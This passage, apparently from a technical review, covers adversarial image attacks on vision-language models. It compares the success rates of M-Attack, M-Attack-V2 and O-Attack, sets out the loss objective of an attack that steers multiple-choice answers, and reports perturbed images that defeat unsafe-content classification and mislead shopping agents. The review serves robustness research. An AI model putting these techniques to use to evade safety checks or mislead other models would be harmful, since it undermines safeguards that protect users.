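M-Attack succeeded on 98% of images with GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' test, but on 29% with GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test. GPT-5.4 may be more robust than GPT-5, but M-Attack-V2 also did worse on GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test (46.5%) than on the newer GPT-6 Astra in Zhao and colleagues' (60%). Nie and colleagues' stricter threshold and different images probably explain much of the gap.

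Comparisons within one study are more informative because the targets and judge are the same for every attack. O-Attack's lead of almost 12 points over M-Attack-V2 is reasonable evidence that it was the better attack in that setting, especially since it used one fewer surrogate model. However, Nie and colleagues presumably tested the version of M-Attack-V2 from before the October revision, and they tuned only their own method on those targets. Nobody has yet compared the two attacks on the GPT-6 models.

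### An attack that mostly failed

In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (August 2026), Braun, Grebe and colleagues reported much lower success rates with the same kind of budget. They wanted to help teachers detect students who copy homework answers from an AI assistant, so they altered the pictures in multiple-choice questions to make the assistant give a particular wrong answer. Honest students would be unlikely to choose that answer as often as those who copied.

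This goal brings back a shared label set, because every model can answer with a letter. If S is the chosen wrong letter, q the text of the question and P_i(S | q, x) the probability that surrogate i answers S, the objective is

$$\min_x \; -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P_i(S \mid q, x) \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

They also averaged over random crops and changes of size. Apart from that, this is the ordinary targeted surrogate average, with the letter as the chosen class. The six surrogates were complete open vision-language models from several developers, so they covered the language half of the problem as well as the image half. With ε = 16/255, the altered images had these effects, averaged over six Claude, Gemini and GPT models:

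| Questions | Still correct | Chosen wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general image understanding) | 91.3% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| MMMU (university-level subjects) | 90.4% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 96.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The highest rate for any single model was 13.7% (ten questions), for GPT-5.4 Nano on MMBench. Scoring required no judge because it only checked whether the answer was the chosen letter.

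Even these low rates may include some ordinary mistakes. Braun and colleagues kept only the questions each assistant answered correctly before the alteration, but a model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. On MMMU, 37% of the errors matched the attacker's chosen answer. With four options, a random wrong answer would match it a third of the time, so the average shows little sign of steering. On MMBench the share was 94%, which can't be chance.

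The method can still be useful despite the low average. When an altered question worked on an assistant, it usually kept working when Braun and colleagues asked it 30 times, so they could test many questions and keep the successful ones. They built a 20-question assignment that, according to their statistical model, would catch at least 95% of students who copied every answer from any of three assistants. It would wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students if teachers' estimates of how students answer are right.

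This selection relied on queries to the assistants, so the assignment as a whole isn't a pure transfer attack. Among other models, the assignment worked fairly well for Gemini 3 Flash, but catching 95% of students who copied from GPT-5.4 would have meant wrongly flagging about 26% of honest ones.

Earlier, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that images optimised to elicit harmful answers rarely transferred from one vision-language model to another.

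### Changing what a model sees and controlling what it does

The chain rule from the section on surrogates suggests why it is so much easier to make a model describe geese than to make it answer "C". It splits the white-box gradient into a factor for the encoder and a factor for the language model. An embedding attack needs only the encoder factor, because it moves the image's features towards those of the reference. Real photographs of geese produce similar features, and the target's developers trained the language model to describe such features correctly, so the attack succeeds when the language model works as intended.

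Making the model give an arbitrary answer also requires the second factor. The attacker needs features that lead the target's language model to a conclusion that the question doesn't support. Two models could agree closely about what a picture shows and still differ in how they turn it into an answer or decide whether to refuse. Perturbations fitted to the surrogates' language models would then have little effect on the target.

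Braun and colleagues' results fit this account. The attack worked best on MMBench, where many questions ask what is in the picture, and worst on ScienceQA, where a model can often answer from the text alone. If the wrong answer would be correct for a different image, the easier kind of attack may be enough.

For the same reason, the distinction is not very reassuring when a model acts directly on its interpretation of an image. Nie and colleagues applied O-Attack to unsafe images and asked models whether each image belonged to a specified unsafe category. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models followed their instructions, but they responded to a harmless scene that wasn't in the image. Qian and Kang's shopping agents, which clicked on the wrong item, may be a similar case.

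O-Attack also lowered accuracy on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1% across six commercial models. This test counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, so it is much less demanding than Braun and colleagues' test, which required one particular wrong answer.

More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model, presumably because the reasoning starts from the same misleading features. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning and on 70% when it reasoned at length. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes noticed suspicious marks and zoomed in on them, but still gave an answer close to the reference image. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against o3.

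The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because the successful and unsuccessful studies differed in more than their goals. Braun and colleagues used a simpler optimiser, and their loss covered only the first word of the reply, which may be a poor predictor of the answer when a model reasons first. They also chose questions with a single correct answer, whereas a description can match a reference in many ways. A fair test would use the same surrogates, photographs, optimiser and closed models, and vary only whether the loss targets a scene or an answer.
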